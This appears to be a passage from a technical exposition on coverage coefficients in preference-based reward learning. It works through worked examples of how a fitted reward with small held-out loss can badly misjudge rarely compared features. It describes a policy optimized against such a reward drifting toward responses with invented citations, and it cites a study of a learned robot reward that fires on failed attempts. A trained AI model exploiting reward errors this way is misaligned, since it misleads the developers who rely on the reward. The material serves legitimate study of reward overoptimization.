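The eigenvectors of the data covariance show where the width is large. Let q₁, …, q_d be unit eigenvectors of Σ_D and μ₁, …, μ_d their eigenvalues, so that μⱼ is the mean squared feature difference along qⱼ. Then

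zᵀΣ_D⁻¹z = ∑ⱼ (qⱼᵀz)² / μⱼ.

A vector of length 1 along qⱼ has width 1/√μⱼ, where μⱼ measures how much the compared pairs vary along qⱼ. If μⱼ is a hundred times smaller for one direction than for another, a vector of the same length is ten times as wide along the first. If μⱼ is zero and z has any component along qⱼ, the width is infinite and the average error puts no limit on the error at z. If z has no such component, the inequality still holds with that direction left out of the sum.

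The widths of the compared pairs are a baseline for judging the width of a new response. The squared width of a compared pair is n times its leverage, and the leverages sum to d, so the mean squared width over the data is exactly d. In a model with 4,096 features, a typical compared pair therefore has a width of about 64, and a new response with that width is no worse covered than a typical pair in the data.

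In the two-feature illustration, the eigenvectors are the features, with eigenvalues 0.9999 and 0.0001. A difference of 1 in feature 1 has width 1.00, and a difference of 1 in feature 2 has width 100. The data-covariance norm was 0.0283, so the bounds are:

| Difference of 1 in | Width | Bound on the gap error | True gap error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 (answered questions) | 1.00 | 0.028 | 0.02 |
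| Feature 2 (invented citations) | 100 | 2.83 | 2 |

Both bounds are √2 times the true error because each feature contributes half of the squared norm. If the weight on feature 1 had been exactly right, an error of 2.83 on feature 2 would have produced the same norm. The fitted weight on feature 2 would then have been 1.83, which is consistent with the norm but exceeds the limit of 1.43 on the length of the weights.

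When Σ_D has no inverse, or only an unstable one, Σ_D + λI replaces it in both factors. Each μⱼ in the sum becomes μⱼ + λ, which caps the width at the length of z divided by √λ but increases the norm. With the recommended λ of about 0.010, the width along feature 2 falls from 100 to 10, the norm of the actual error rises from 0.028 to 0.20, and their product is 2.0. So a moderate width that comes from a large λ doesn't guarantee a small error.

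A developer doesn't know the norm and must use a guaranteed bound on it instead. In the illustration, with λ at 0.010, the proof of the earlier bound gives a regularized norm of at most 0.42, which lowers the limit for the error on feature 2 from 23 to 4.2. A limit of 4.2 is still no use, because two weight vectors of length at most 1.43 can't differ by more than 2.86.

### How many comparisons a given width requires

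If new pairs come from the same source as the old ones, Σ_D stays about the same, and so does the width of each response. Only the norm shrinks, in proportion to 1/√n. To keep the product of norm and width below a fixed error, we therefore need a number of comparisons proportional to the squared width.

If m pairs differ by 1 in one feature and in nothing else, the standard error of that feature's fitted weight is about 1/√(0.197m), where 0.197 is the slope of the sigmoid at a gap of 1. A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 509 such pairs. In the illustration, nearly every pair varies in feature 1, so about 509 comparisons are enough to estimate its weight this precisely. Only one pair in 10,000 varies in feature 2, so estimating its weight equally well takes about 5.1 million comparisons. The ratio between the two counts, 10,000, is the square of the ratio of widths.

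Zhu and colleagues show that a better fitting method can't avoid this growth in general. Their construction has d/3 prompts, each with three responses, A, B and C. Nearly all the comparisons are between B and C, and only a share of 2/Λ² are between A and C, where Λ is a limit on the coverage width. C has the lowest reward, and A's reward is slightly above or slightly below B's, which can differ from prompt to prompt. A learner must find out which of A and B is better, but few labels involve A, and with fewer such labels per prompt, larger differences between A and B go undetected. Once n exceeds a constant times dΛ², for every method there is some true reward under which its policy falls short of the best one by at least a constant times Λ√(d/n). For a fixed shortfall, the required n again grows as Λ².

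### The mean reward of a policy

A policy produces many responses, and developers usually want to know its mean reward. For a linear reward, this depends only on the policy's mean feature vector φ̄_π, the average of φ(s, a) over prompts and over the policy's responses to them. The true mean reward is wᵀφ̄_π and the fitted one is ŵᵀφ̄_π. Comparisons determine only gaps, however, so one first subtracts a fixed baseline v, the reference vector. The single-policy concentrability coefficient is the coverage width of what remains:

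C_π = √((φ̄_π − v)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹(φ̄_π − v)).

The error in the policy's mean reward, measured relative to the baseline, is then at most C_π times the regularized norm of Δ. "Single-policy" means the data need to cover only the policy in question. Older conditions, such as uniform coverage, require the compared pairs to vary by some minimum amount in every direction. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) uses uniform coverage for its simplest algorithm.

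If v is the mean feature vector of the reference policy, Δᵀ(φ̄_π − v) is the amount by which the fitted reward overstates π's improvement over the reference policy. In the illustration, suppose that the trained policy's responses answer on average 0.5 more questions and invent 0.3 more citations than the reference policy's. The improvement is 0.81 under the fitted weights (1.02, 1) and 0.2 under the true weights (1, −1), so the fitted reward overstates it by 0.61. The coefficient is 30 and the bound is 0.85.

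### Choosing the reference vector

Without a reference vector, the coefficient can be infinite even when the comparisons determine everything that matters. In the earlier example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0), the data covariance has a 1 for feature 2 and zeros elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues compute the width of the response (1, 1) with v = 0, which is

√(1/λ + 1/(1 + λ)).

This is 10 at λ = 0.01 and 100 at λ = 0.0001, and it grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The growth comes entirely from feature 1, which adds the same amount to both rewards. If v is instead the other response, (1, 0), subtracting it from (1, 1) leaves (0, 1), whose width is 1/√(1 + λ), at most 1. Subtracting v shifts every policy's reward by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

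Subtracting a reference vector v does not remove real uncertainty about how responses compare. Suppose the policy can also write the third response considered earlier, with features (3, 0). Subtracting (1, 0) leaves (2, 0), with width 2/√λ, which again grows without limit as λ shrinks. No choice of v makes all three widths finite at λ = 0, because the comparisons do not determine the gap between (3, 0) and the other responses.

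As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the feature vector that appears most often in the data. With many prompts, this can make the coefficient needlessly large if some features depend only on the prompt. Suppose one feature is the prompt's length, which averages 40 words, and the most common feature vector belongs to a 25-word prompt. Every policy's mean feature vector then differs from v by 15 in that entry. Both responses in a compared pair have the same prompt length, so the coefficient is at least 15/√λ for every policy, even though prompt length can't favor one policy over another.

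Zhan and colleagues avoid the problem by subtracting the mean reward of a reference policy, which in the linear case means setting v to that policy's mean feature vector. If both means are taken over the same prompts, features that depend only on the prompt cancel exactly. Zhan and colleagues recommend using the policy that supplied one response in each compared pair as the reference. That policy's own coefficient is zero, so every other policy is compared with a baseline that has no error.

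### Mean reward, single responses and squared error

A small C_π guarantees an accurate mean reward, but the errors on individual responses may still be large. People often confuse these two errors with each other and with the mean squared error over the policy's responses. Let x_π be the features of the policy's response minus those of a reference policy's response to the same prompt, and let v be the reference policy's mean feature vector. C_π limits the error in the mean reward, |Δᵀ(φ̄_π − v)|, while the width of x_π limits the error on a single response, |Δᵀx_π|.

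The mean squared error involves the covariance of the policy's own pairs, Σ_π, the average of x_π times its transpose. By the same algebra as for the data, this error is ΔᵀΣ_πΔ. Let C be the smallest number for which

uᵀΣ_πu ≤ C · uᵀΣ_Du for every vector u.

Let C be the largest ratio, over all directions, of the variation in the policy's pairs to the variation in the data. The root-mean-square error on the policy's pairs is at most √C times the data-covariance norm of the parameter error, and a parameter error along the direction with the largest ratio attains this bound. Mandal and colleagues use this coefficient for pairs of responses, and their bound on the chosen policy's shortfall grows with the coefficient's square root. *Bi-Level Offline Policy Optimization with Limited Exploration* (2023) calls it the relative condition number and describes it as never larger than the corresponding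 coefficient built from ratios of probabilities.

An example shows how much the three errors can differ. In the illustration, suppose the reference policy always writes the same response. Half of the trained policy's responses answer one more question than the reference response and invent one more citation, so x_π = (1, 1). The other half answer one more question but invent one fewer citation, so x_π = (1, −1). The differences in citations cancel, so the mean difference is (1, 0). With Δ = (0.02, 2), the errors on the two kinds of response are 2.02 and −1.98, which average 0.02.

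| Error | Factor multiplying the norm | Bound | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the mean reward | C_π = 1.00 | 0.028 | 0.02 |
| On a single response | width = 100 | 2.83 | 2.02 or 1.98 |
| Root mean square over the responses | √C = 100 | 2.83 | 2.00 |

The fitted reward puts the policy's mean improvement over the reference policy at 1.02, close to the true value of 1, so it correctly shows that the policy is better on average. But it puts the advantage over the reference response at 2.02 for the response with the extra citation, where the true advantage is 0, and at 0.02 for the response with fewer citations, where the true advantage is 2. Anyone who uses this reward to choose between the two responses will choose the worse one. Errors can also cancel across prompts, for example when the reward overrates answers to medical questions and underrates answers to legal ones.

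The factors have a fixed order:

C_π² ≤ C ≤ (mean squared width of x_π) ≤ d · C.

Gabbianelli, Okolo and colleagues (2023), in *Offline Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for Linear MDPs*, prove the last two inequalities for learning from observed rewards, and the same algebra also applies to feature differences. The mean squared width is the sum of the eigenvalues of Σ_D^(−1/2) Σ_π Σ_D^(−1/2), and C is the largest of them. None of the d eigenvalues is negative, so the sum lies between C and d times C. They also show that the squared width of the mean equals the mean squared width minus a variance, which measures how much the responses differ after rescaling by the data covariance. In the small case, the mean squared width is 10,001, and 10,000 of that is variance that cancels in the mean, so the squared width of the mean is 1.

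C_π is the smallest of these factors, so assuming that it is bounded places the weakest requirement on the data. *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a bound on the width of the mean feature vector as essentially the weakest coverage assumption in the offline reinforcement learning literature. Many earlier results instead required a bound on the average width of single feature vectors. A weak assumption is an advantage in a theorem about a policy's mean reward, but it provides little assurance about single responses.

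The value of C also depends on which pairs represent the policy. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, measure each response's features relative to the policy's average for that prompt. This removes the need for a reference vector and gives, up to a factor of 2, the covariance of pairs in which both responses come from the policy. But suppose a policy always gives the same response to a given prompt, with one more invented citation than the reference response. This covariance is then zero, and so is C, even though the error relative to the reference response is always 2. Kim and colleagues exclude this case by assuming their target policy varies in every direction. Pairing the policy's response with one from the data, as Mandal and colleagues allow, gives C = 10,000 here, which reflects the extra citation.

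Kim and colleagues also prove a lower bound for pairs sampled from a fixed starting policy. In their worst case, the KL divergence between the target policy and any learned policy is at least of order C/n, up to a ceiling that depends on d. Here C is the largest coefficient among starting policies within a given distance of the target. The number of comparisons needed for a given divergence therefore grows in proportion to C, as it did with the squared width for a single response.

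The conversion multiplies every error in the norm, including errors that more data can't remove. Mandal and colleagues assume an adversary can alter a fraction ε of the comparisons. Their bound on the policy's shortfall contains a term proportional to √(Cε), which doesn't shrink as n grows. With C = 10,000, altering one comparison in 10,000 makes Cε equal to 1. In the illustration, that comparison could be the only pair that varies in feature 2.

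## Choosing a coefficient when the reward is not linear

The coverage width requires a fixed list of features, which developers don't have when they train the whole network rather than only its final layer. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) notes that the confidence bound for linear rewards does not automatically apply to reward models trained this way. The gap error and its root mean square over the compared pairs are still well defined. A developer can convert that average into a bound for a policy's responses by using either the set of rewards under consideration or the probabilities of each response under the policy and the data source.

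### The largest ratio over a reward class

For a candidate reward r′, let f(s, a) = r′(s, a) − r(s, a) be its pointwise error, the amount by which it misses the true reward of a single response. The gap error on a pair (a, b) is then f(s, a) − f(s, b). Let P be the distribution of the compared pairs. Let Q be the distribution of pairs in which a comes from the policy π and b from a reference policy. Zhan and colleagues build a coefficient from these distributions and a class of candidate rewards:

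C_class = largest value, over r′ in the class, of |E_Q[f(s, a) − f(s, b)]| / √(E_P[(f(s, a) − f(s, b))²]).

The numerator is the error in π's mean improvement over the reference policy, and the denominator is the root-mean-square gap error on the data. If a candidate reward's root-mean-square gap error is ε, its error in the improvement is therefore at most C_class · ε. Zhan and colleagues combine this with their bound on ε to limit how far robust planning over a confidence set can fall short of π. Their definition has no absolute value because they only need to limit how much a plausible reward understates π's improvement. A developer who suspects that training has exploited overrated responses also needs to limit how much the reward overstates it.

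The numerator is the difference between the average of f under π and its average under the reference policy. If the two policies are the same, this difference is zero for every candidate, so the coefficient is zero however wrong the candidates are. This makes sense because no data is needed to know that a policy's improvement over itself is zero.

The coefficient depends on which errors the class allows. In the two-feature illustration, one policy answers 0.5 more questions and invents 0.3 more citations than the reference policy. If the class contains all weight vectors of length at most 1.43, C_class for this policy is 30, the same as the linear coefficient. The limit on length doesn't lower it, because halving an error halves both the numerator and the denominator, and the class allows small errors in every direction. If the developer knew that the weight on invented citations was −1,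 all errors would lie along feature 1 and the coefficient would be 0.5. But if the developer were wrong about that weight, the true reward would lie outside the class and the bound would no longer hold.

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) replaces the worst candidate with an average over a Bayesian posterior, which weights candidates by how plausible they are given the data and a prior. This average never exceeds the worst case, but the result depends on the prior.

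### Why the data must cover whole responses

Zhan and colleagues prove that it isn't enough for the data to cover each part of a good response separately. Suppose a response has two parts, each in style A or style B, and half of the compared responses are AB and half are BA. One possible reward gives 1 for each part in style A, and another gives 1 for each part in style B. AB and BA both earn 1 in total under either reward, so each is equally likely to be preferred and the comparisons cannot distinguish the rewards.

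The best response is AA under one reward and BB under the other, each with a total of 2. Any response's totals under the two rewards add up to 2, so any policy falls short of the best by at least 1 under one of them, and more comparisons don't help. Yet each style appears in each part in half of the data, so the best policy's probabilities for each part are at most twice the data's. For the whole response AA, the ratio is infinite because AA never appears in the data. The covariance also reflects this lack of coverage. If the features record whether each part is in style A, the data vary along (1, −1), the difference between AB and BA, but not along (1, 1), the difference between AA and BB.

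Another of their lower bounds covers data that contain the best response, but only rarely. Suppose a response makes up a fraction 1/C of the data and its reward is slightly above or below that of the only alternative. Then less than a fraction 2/C of the pairs compare the two. With n pairs, no method can reliably detect a reward difference much smaller than √(C/n), so every method has a shortfall of that order in some case. The upper bound from C_class also grows at most as √(C/n), apart from factors for the slope of the sigmoid and the size of the class. This rate is a worst case over arbitrary rewards, and a class with shared features can do better.

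*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) describes a later result that turns scores for whole sequences into rewards for single steps. Its statistical efficiency depends on the coverage of each state and action, which can be much better than the coverage of whole sequences. In the example above, AB and BA would both score 1 under either reward, so even exact scores could not distinguish the two rewards, and the conversion must rely on some further condition. The result also helps little with a language model, whose state is the whole text so far. The last state and the last token together make up the complete response, so covering them means covering the complete response.

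### The χ² coefficient

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) uses probabilities in place of a reward class. Let D be the distribution of prompts and responses on which developers train the reward model, and let D_π be the distribution that the policy produces in use. The density ratio ρ(s, a) is the probability of a prompt and response under D_π divided by their probability under D.

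The fitted and the true objective contain the same KL penalty, which cancels when one subtracts them. Only the mean pointwise error under D_π remains. Their Lemma 5 bounds it in two steps:

|E_{D_π}[f]| = |E_D[ρf]| ≤ √(E_D[ρ²]) · √(E_D[f²]).

The equality reweights the data so that each response counts as often as it does under the policy. It requires D to give some probability to everything that the policy can produce. The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, as in the linear case. Since ρ averages 1 under D, E_D[ρ²] is 1 plus the variance of ρ, and this variance is the χ² divergence of D_π from D. The χ² coefficient is therefore

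C_χ² = √(1 + χ²(D_π ‖ D)).

The χ² divergence appears only because the bound starts from a squared error. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) points out that, without the squared error, there is no prior reason to prefer the χ² divergence to other measures of how much two distributions differ.

Tang and colleagues split the coefficient into a factor for prompts and a factor for responses:

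C_χ² ≤ C_prompt · C_policy.

C_prompt is the root mean square of the ratio between each prompt's probability in use and its probability in the labeled data. C_policy is the same quantity for responses to a single prompt, taken at the prompt where it is largest. Suppose legal questions make up 5 percent of the labeled prompts but 50 percent of prompts in use, and the mix within each group is unchanged. Then C_prompt is √(0.05 × 10² + 0.95 × 0.526²), or about 2.3. Even if the policy's responses to each prompt are distributed as in the data, a root-mean-square error of 0.1 means the mean error can be as high as 0.23. If C_policy is 3, the limit rises to 0.69. The split separates errors that can be reduced by labeling different prompts from those that can be reduced by labeling different responses. The resulting bound can be loose, since one unusual prompt may determine C_policy for all of them.

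The denominator of the ratio must come from the policy that supplied the labeled responses. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) stress in *Sail into the Headwind* that developers often reuse preference data collected from other models. The trained policy can then produce responses that are rare in the data even when its KL divergence from its starting point is small.

Tang and colleagues also note that E_D[f²], the squared error in their bound, typically can't be observed from preference labels. A reward model that scores every response to a prompt 0.3 too high has a squared error of 0.09 on that prompt, yet it predicts every comparison correctly. We can avoid this problem by applying the same two steps to pairs. We replace f with the gap error, and D and D_π with P and Q. The resulting bound depends on the root-mean-square gap error, which the earlier theorems limit. This error is still hard to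 measure directly because held-out log-loss includes the unknown entropy of the labels.

### The ordering of the coefficients

The maximum density ratio is the largest value that ρ takes anywhere. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this maximum and a coefficient based on the average ratio over the policy's own responses to analyze sampling methods. When all the quantities refer to the same pair distributions P and Q,

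C_class ≤ C_χ² ≤ √(maximum density ratio).

To prove this, let ρ be the ratio of Q to P, and let g be the gap error of any candidate in the class. By the argument above,

|E_Q[g]| = |E_P[ρg]| ≤ √(E_P[ρ²]) · √(E_P[g²]).

Dividing by the last factor shows that the candidate's ratio is at most C_χ². This is true for every candidate, so the largest such ratio, C_class, is also at most C_χ². For the other inequality, E_P[ρ²] equals E_Q[ρ], the average of the density ratio ρ over the policy's own pairs. An average can't exceed the maximum. If ρ is undefined because Q includes pairs that never occur under P, both density-based coefficients are infinite and the ordering still holds.

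All three can be equal. In the illustration, suppose that the policy's response always differs from the reference response only by one invented citation. Only one compared pair in 10,000 differs in this way, so the density ratio is 10,000 on every pair in Q. C_χ², the square root of the maximum density ratio, and the coverage width are then all 100.

They can also differ even when the class contains every possible reward. Suppose that both responses in each compared pair are independent draws from one policy, which also serves as the reference policy, and that the prompts don't shift. The mean squared gap error is then twice the variance of f over responses to the same prompt. Repeating the Cauchy–Schwarz step with f measured from its mean for each prompt gives

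C_class = √(χ²/2),

where χ² compares π's responses with those of the data policy. This is smaller than √(1 + χ²) because a gap error is a difference of two pointwise errors and can't be an arbitrary function of the pair.

### Long responses

A language model's probability for a response is the product of its token probabilities, so the density ratio is the product of the per-token ratios. If a policy makes each token of a 500-token response 1.1 times as likely as the data source does, the ratio for the whole response is 1.1⁵⁰⁰, or about 5 × 10²⁰.

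The KL divergence of whole responses adds up over tokens in the same way. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which studies how to evaluate a language model from another model's logged responses, finds that a divergence of only 0.03 per token leaves negligible coverage at typical lengths of 100 to 500 tokens, where the total divergence is 3 to 15. Since the average of ρ over the policy's responses is at least the exponential of the average of log ρ, C_χ² is at least exp(KL/2), which is 4.5 for a divergence of 3 and about 1,800 for 15.

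The true value may be far larger. *Clip Your Sequences Fairly* (2025) shows that the log ratio for a whole response is approximately Gaussian, and in its measurements during training, the spread of the log ratio grows roughly as the square root of length. If the log ratio were exactly Gaussian, C_χ² would equal exp(KL), which is 20 and 3.3 million for the same two divergences.

Many of the differences behind these numbers may have nothing to do with the reward. In a simulation in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, the score depended only on the first token, while responses ranged from 25 to 400 tokens. For medium and large policy changes, the error of estimates that reweighted the data by density ratios grew from about 0.02 to about 0.5 as responses got longer. Scoring fresh responses from the policy gave an error of about 0.01 at every length. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL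 Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) points out more generally that a density ratio ignores the structure of the reward class, so it doesn't precisely measure the quality of the data.

A calculation shows how far the coefficients can separate. Suppose that a response contains 50 independent choices between two phrasings. The data source picks each phrasing half the time, and the policy picks one of them 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that the reward is a weighted sum with a separate unknown weight for each choice, and that both responses in a compared pair come from the data source. Each choice then has a mean squared difference of 0.5 in the data and a mean difference of 0.4 between the policy and the source, so

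C_class = √(50 × 0.4²/0.5) = 4.

For a single choice, the squared density ratio averages (1.8² + 0.2²)/2 = 1.64. Over 50 choices, C_χ² is √(1.64⁵⁰), or about 235,000, and the square root of the maximum ratio is about 2.4 million. Doubling the number of choices multiplies C_class by √2 but squares the other two. C_class is small because the reward is assumed to be a weighted sum. If the reward could depend on every combination of phrasings, C_class would be about 166,000.

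Length alone doesn't make the ratio large, though. For the exact optimum of the KL-penalized objective, the ratio to the reference policy is exp(r′/β) divided by a constant that depends only on the prompt. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses this form to bound the average density ratio between the optimal policies for the true reward r and another reward r′. For a single prompt, that average is at most the square of the mean of exp(|r′ − r|/β) over responses from the optimal policy for r. If the reference policy supplied the data and the fitted rewards of its responses are Gaussian with standard deviation 1, C_χ² is exp(1/(2β²)) at any response length. That is 1.6 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 270,000 at β = 0.2. Actual training rarely reaches this optimum exactly and may change token probabilities in ways that don't affect the reward.

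### Best-of-N sampling

One common way of using a reward model has a density ratio that we can calculate exactly. In best-of-N sampling, a developer draws N responses from a policy and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. Suppose that the same policy supplied the data and that its scores vary continuously, so that ties don't occur. Let u be the fraction of the policy's responses that score below a given response. Under the policy itself, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The highest of N draws has density Nuᴺ⁻¹, so the density ratio is Nuᴺ⁻¹ and

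E_D[ρ²] = N² ∫₀¹ u²ᴺ⁻² du = N²/(2N − 1).

The ratio is largest at the top score, where it equals N. The values in the following table are calculated from these formulas, not measured. They assume a root-mean-square pointwise error of 0.1 under the policy that supplied the data.

| N | C_χ² | Square root of the maximum ratio | Largest mean error allowed by C_χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.15 |
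| 16 | 2.9 | 4 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 7.1 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 32 | 2.2 |

The coefficient grows roughly as √(N/2), regardless of response length. The last column bounds the mean pointwise error, which is the average difference between the fitted and true rewards of the selected responses. If the guarantee is on gap errors instead, the coefficient is √(χ²/2), which is 1.9 at N = 16 and 15.8 at N = 1,000. With a root-mean-square gap error of 0.1, the fitted reward's estimate of the mean improvement over ordinary sampling can then be off by up to 0.19 at N = 16 and 1.6 at N = 1,000.

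If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no error can exceed 1, so the limit of 2.2 is uninformative. Errors close to 1 are still possible. For example, a reward that is wrong by 1 on the top-scoring 1 percent of responses and exact elsewhere has a root-mean-square error of 0.1, but the best of 1,000 draws almost always comes from that 1 percent.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) observe in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* that theoretical work on such methods usually leaves the reward model's error as a term in its bounds, without deriving it from the preference data.

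### What a developer can compute

Some theorems define the coefficient for the optimal policy. Nobody knows that policy in advance, so one can't compute this coefficient exactly from data, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The coefficient for a policy that has already been trained avoids this problem. Before training, a developer who plans to maximize the fitted reward doesn't know which policy training will produce, so *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) bounds the shortfall of such a greedy policy with a coefficient that covers all the policies in a set determined by the reward class. For a pessimistic policy, the optimal policy's coefficient is enough to bound the shortfall.

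C_class depends on the unknown true reward, so a developer has to substitute candidate rewards that fit the data. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty about a sequence's reward as the largest disagreement between two rewards in a confidence set. A developer can similarly compare two candidates' disagreement on the policy's responses with their disagreement on the data, but a search over neural networks may miss the worst pair.

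The square of C_χ² is the average of ρ over the policy's responses. It can be estimated from sampled responses when both models' probabilities are available, but the estimate can be far too low when responses are long. In the Gaussian case with a KL divergence of 15, the responses that dominate the average have a log ρ about 5.5 standard deviations above its mean. Values that high occur about twice in 100 million draws, so a sample of 10,000 will almost certainly contain none.

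When errors can't exceed 1, a cutoff M on the ratio avoids the worst of this. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz only to responses with ρ at most M gives

|E_{D_π}[f]| ≤ √M · √(E_D[f²]) + (share of the policy's responses with ρ above M).

If 1 percent of the policy's responses never occur in the data and the ratio is at most 4 for the rest, C_χ² is infinite. In the same case, the cutoff bound is 0.21 with M = 4 and a root-mean-square error of 0.1.

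| Coefficient | Inputs | Can one compute it from samples? | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-based, C_class | A reward class, the compared pairs, and responses from the policy and the reference policy | Only approximately, with candidates that fit the data in place of the true reward | Too small if the class excludes the true reward or the search misses the worst candidate |
| χ², C_χ² | Probabilities of responses under the policy and the data source, and of prompts if they shift | Yes for modest shifts; for long responses the estimate is often far too low | Very large because of differences in wording that don't affect the reward |
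| Maximum density ratio | The same probabilities, for every possible response | No, a sample gives only a lower limit; for best-of-N the maximum is N | Infinite if the policy can write a single response that the data source never writes |
| Share of responses above a cutoff M | The same probabilities for sampled responses, and a limit on the size of the error | Yes, by counting | Uninformative if most of the policy's responses exceed the cutoff |

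## Why a small average loss allows large errors where the optimizer moves

A reward error in a direction where the compared pairs hardly differ has almost no effect on held-out log-loss or accuracy, but the optimizer can still move the policy far in that direction.

### What log-loss and accuracy miss

In the two-feature illustration, the true weights are (1, −1) and the fitted weights are (1.02, 1). On new pairs from the same source, the fitted reward's log-loss exceeds the lowest possible value, 0.58, by about 0.00009. Its accuracy is also close to the best possible. Every true gap is 1 or −1, so the true reward predicts 73.1 percent of the labels correctly. The fitted reward matches this except on the 1 in 10,000 pairs that differ in feature 2, where it predicts 26.9 percent correctly. Its overall accuracy is therefore 0.0046 percentage points lower, or one extra mistake in about 22,000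 comparisons. A held-out set of 10,000 pairs has a 37 percent chance of containing no pair that differs in feature 2, in which case no statistic computed from it can reveal the error in that feature's weight.

Suppose a policy chooses between a response and the same response with one more invented citation, and the reference policy picks each half the time. The fitted reward is 1 higher for the version with the extra citation. With a penalty weight β of 0.25, the optimal policy picks that version with probability σ(1/0.25), or 98 percent. The mean fitted reward rises by 0.48, and the mean true reward falls by the same amount.

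A developer who suspected the problem could measure accuracy on only the pairs that differ in citations. Twenty such pairs would probably be enough to reveal it, because the fitted reward would correctly predict about 5 of the labels and the true reward about 15. But collecting twenty takes about 200,000 comparisons from this source, and the developer has to know which feature to check.

*CriticHack* (2026), a study of learned rewards that score a robot's actions from images, gives a real example of an error in the behavior that training rewards. In a drawer task, a success detector fired on a larger share of attempts that used the wrong object than of successful attempts.

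Accuracy also doesn't measure the sizes of the gaps between rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that, for almost any two accuracy values, there are reward models with those accuracies for which training with the more accurate one raises the true reward much more slowly. The slower one gives nearly equal rewards to the responses that the initial policy produces, so training gets little signal. This failure differs from the one in the illustration, where training moves quickly in a harmful direction.

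### Four responses and one misleading label

Zhu and colleagues prove that a greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest fitted reward, can keep failing as the number of comparisons grows. Their example has one prompt and four responses with three features each. The true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), which sum to zero, and the weight vector's length is limited to B = 2. Labelers compare a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 of the n comparisons and a₂ with a₃ in the remaining one, so a₄ is never compared with anything.

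The feature difference between a₁ and a₂ is (0, 1, 0), so the n − 1 comparisons determine the weight on feature 2 more precisely as n grows. The difference between a₂ and a₃ is (1, 0, 0), so the estimated weight on feature 1 depends on a single label. Because the true reward of a₂ is 1 lower than that of a₃, a₂ wins that comparison with probability σ(−1), or about 0.27.

Suppose that a₂ does win. The likelihood then rises with the weight on feature 1, and only the constraints on the weights stop it. Let the weight on feature 2 be 0.1, as it will be very nearly for large n. The weights must sum to zero, so a weight u on feature 1 requires a weight of −u − 0.1 on feature 3. The limit on the length becomes

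u² + 0.1² + (u + 0.1)² ≤ 4,

and the largest u that satisfies it is 1.36. The fitted weights are therefore about (1.36, 0.1, −1.46).

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward when a₂ beats a₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 | 1.36 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The greedy policy picks a₁, whose true reward is 1 lower than that of the best response, a₄. More comparisons of a₁ with a₂ don't help because they give no information about feature 1. If a₃ wins instead, the fitted weight on feature 1 is negative and the greedy policy picks a₄. For large n, the average loss is therefore about 0.27.

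The theorem gives a lower figure, an average loss of at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Its proof multiplies the probability of the misleading label, which exceeds 0.26, by the probability that the other n − 1 labels are typical, which is at least one half. The proof assumes n > 500 for this second factor. For large n the second factor is unnecessary, because once the weight on feature 1 is positive, a₁ scores above a₄ and a₂ above a₃ whatever the weight on feature 2, so the greedy policy picks a₁ or a₂.

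Meanwhile the average error shrinks as n grows. The data covariance has entries 1/n for feature 1, (n − 1)/n for feature 2 and 0 for feature 3. The error on feature 1 is 2.36, which contributes 2.36²/n to the squared norm, and the sampling error on feature 2 contributes about 4/n. The norm, which is the root-mean-square gap error, is then typically about 3.1/√n, or 0.031 at 10,000 comparisons and 0.0031 at a million. The difference between a₁ and a₄ is (1, 0, 0), and its coverage width is √n. The product of norm and width therefore stays at about 3.1 for every n, and the true error on that difference stays at 2.36.

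The best response is well covered throughout. With a₃ as the reference vector, the width of a₄ is √(n/(n − 1)), which is close to 1, even though no labeler ever sees a₄. It differs from a₃ exactly as a₁ differs from a₂, and the data contain n − 1 comparisons of that kind. To see why this doesn't protect the greedy policy, let a* be the best response and â the one with the highest fitted reward. Measured relative to a₃, the shortfall is

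r(a*) − r(â) = [r(a*) − r̂(a*)] + [r̂(a*) − r̂(â)] + [r̂(â) − r(â)].

Good coverage of a* keeps the left bracket small. The middle bracket is never positive, because the chosen response â maximizes the fitted reward r̂. The right bracket is the amount by which r̂ overestimates the reward of â, and only coverage of â limits it. With a misleading label, the three brackets are 0, −1.36 and 2.36, which sum to 1. A pessimistic policy, which subtracts a multiple of the width from each fitted reward, succeeds on the same data, and its loss falls as 1/√n.

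### When more comparisons do help

An important limit of the example is that the rare pair's share of the data is 1/n, so each n has a different data source, and a larger data set never contains more information about feature 1. In practice, developers usually collect more comparisons from the same source, so doubling the total also doubles the expected number of rare ones.

Suppose that one in 10,000 comparisons informs the weak weight, as in the two-feature illustration, and that this share stays fixed as the dataset grows. With 10,000 comparisons, a single label determines the weight's sign, and that sign is wrong 27 percent of the time. With 110,000 comparisons, there are about 11 such labels, and the majority gives the wrong sign 4.8 percent of the time. With about a million, there are 101, and the chance of a wrong majority is below one in a million.

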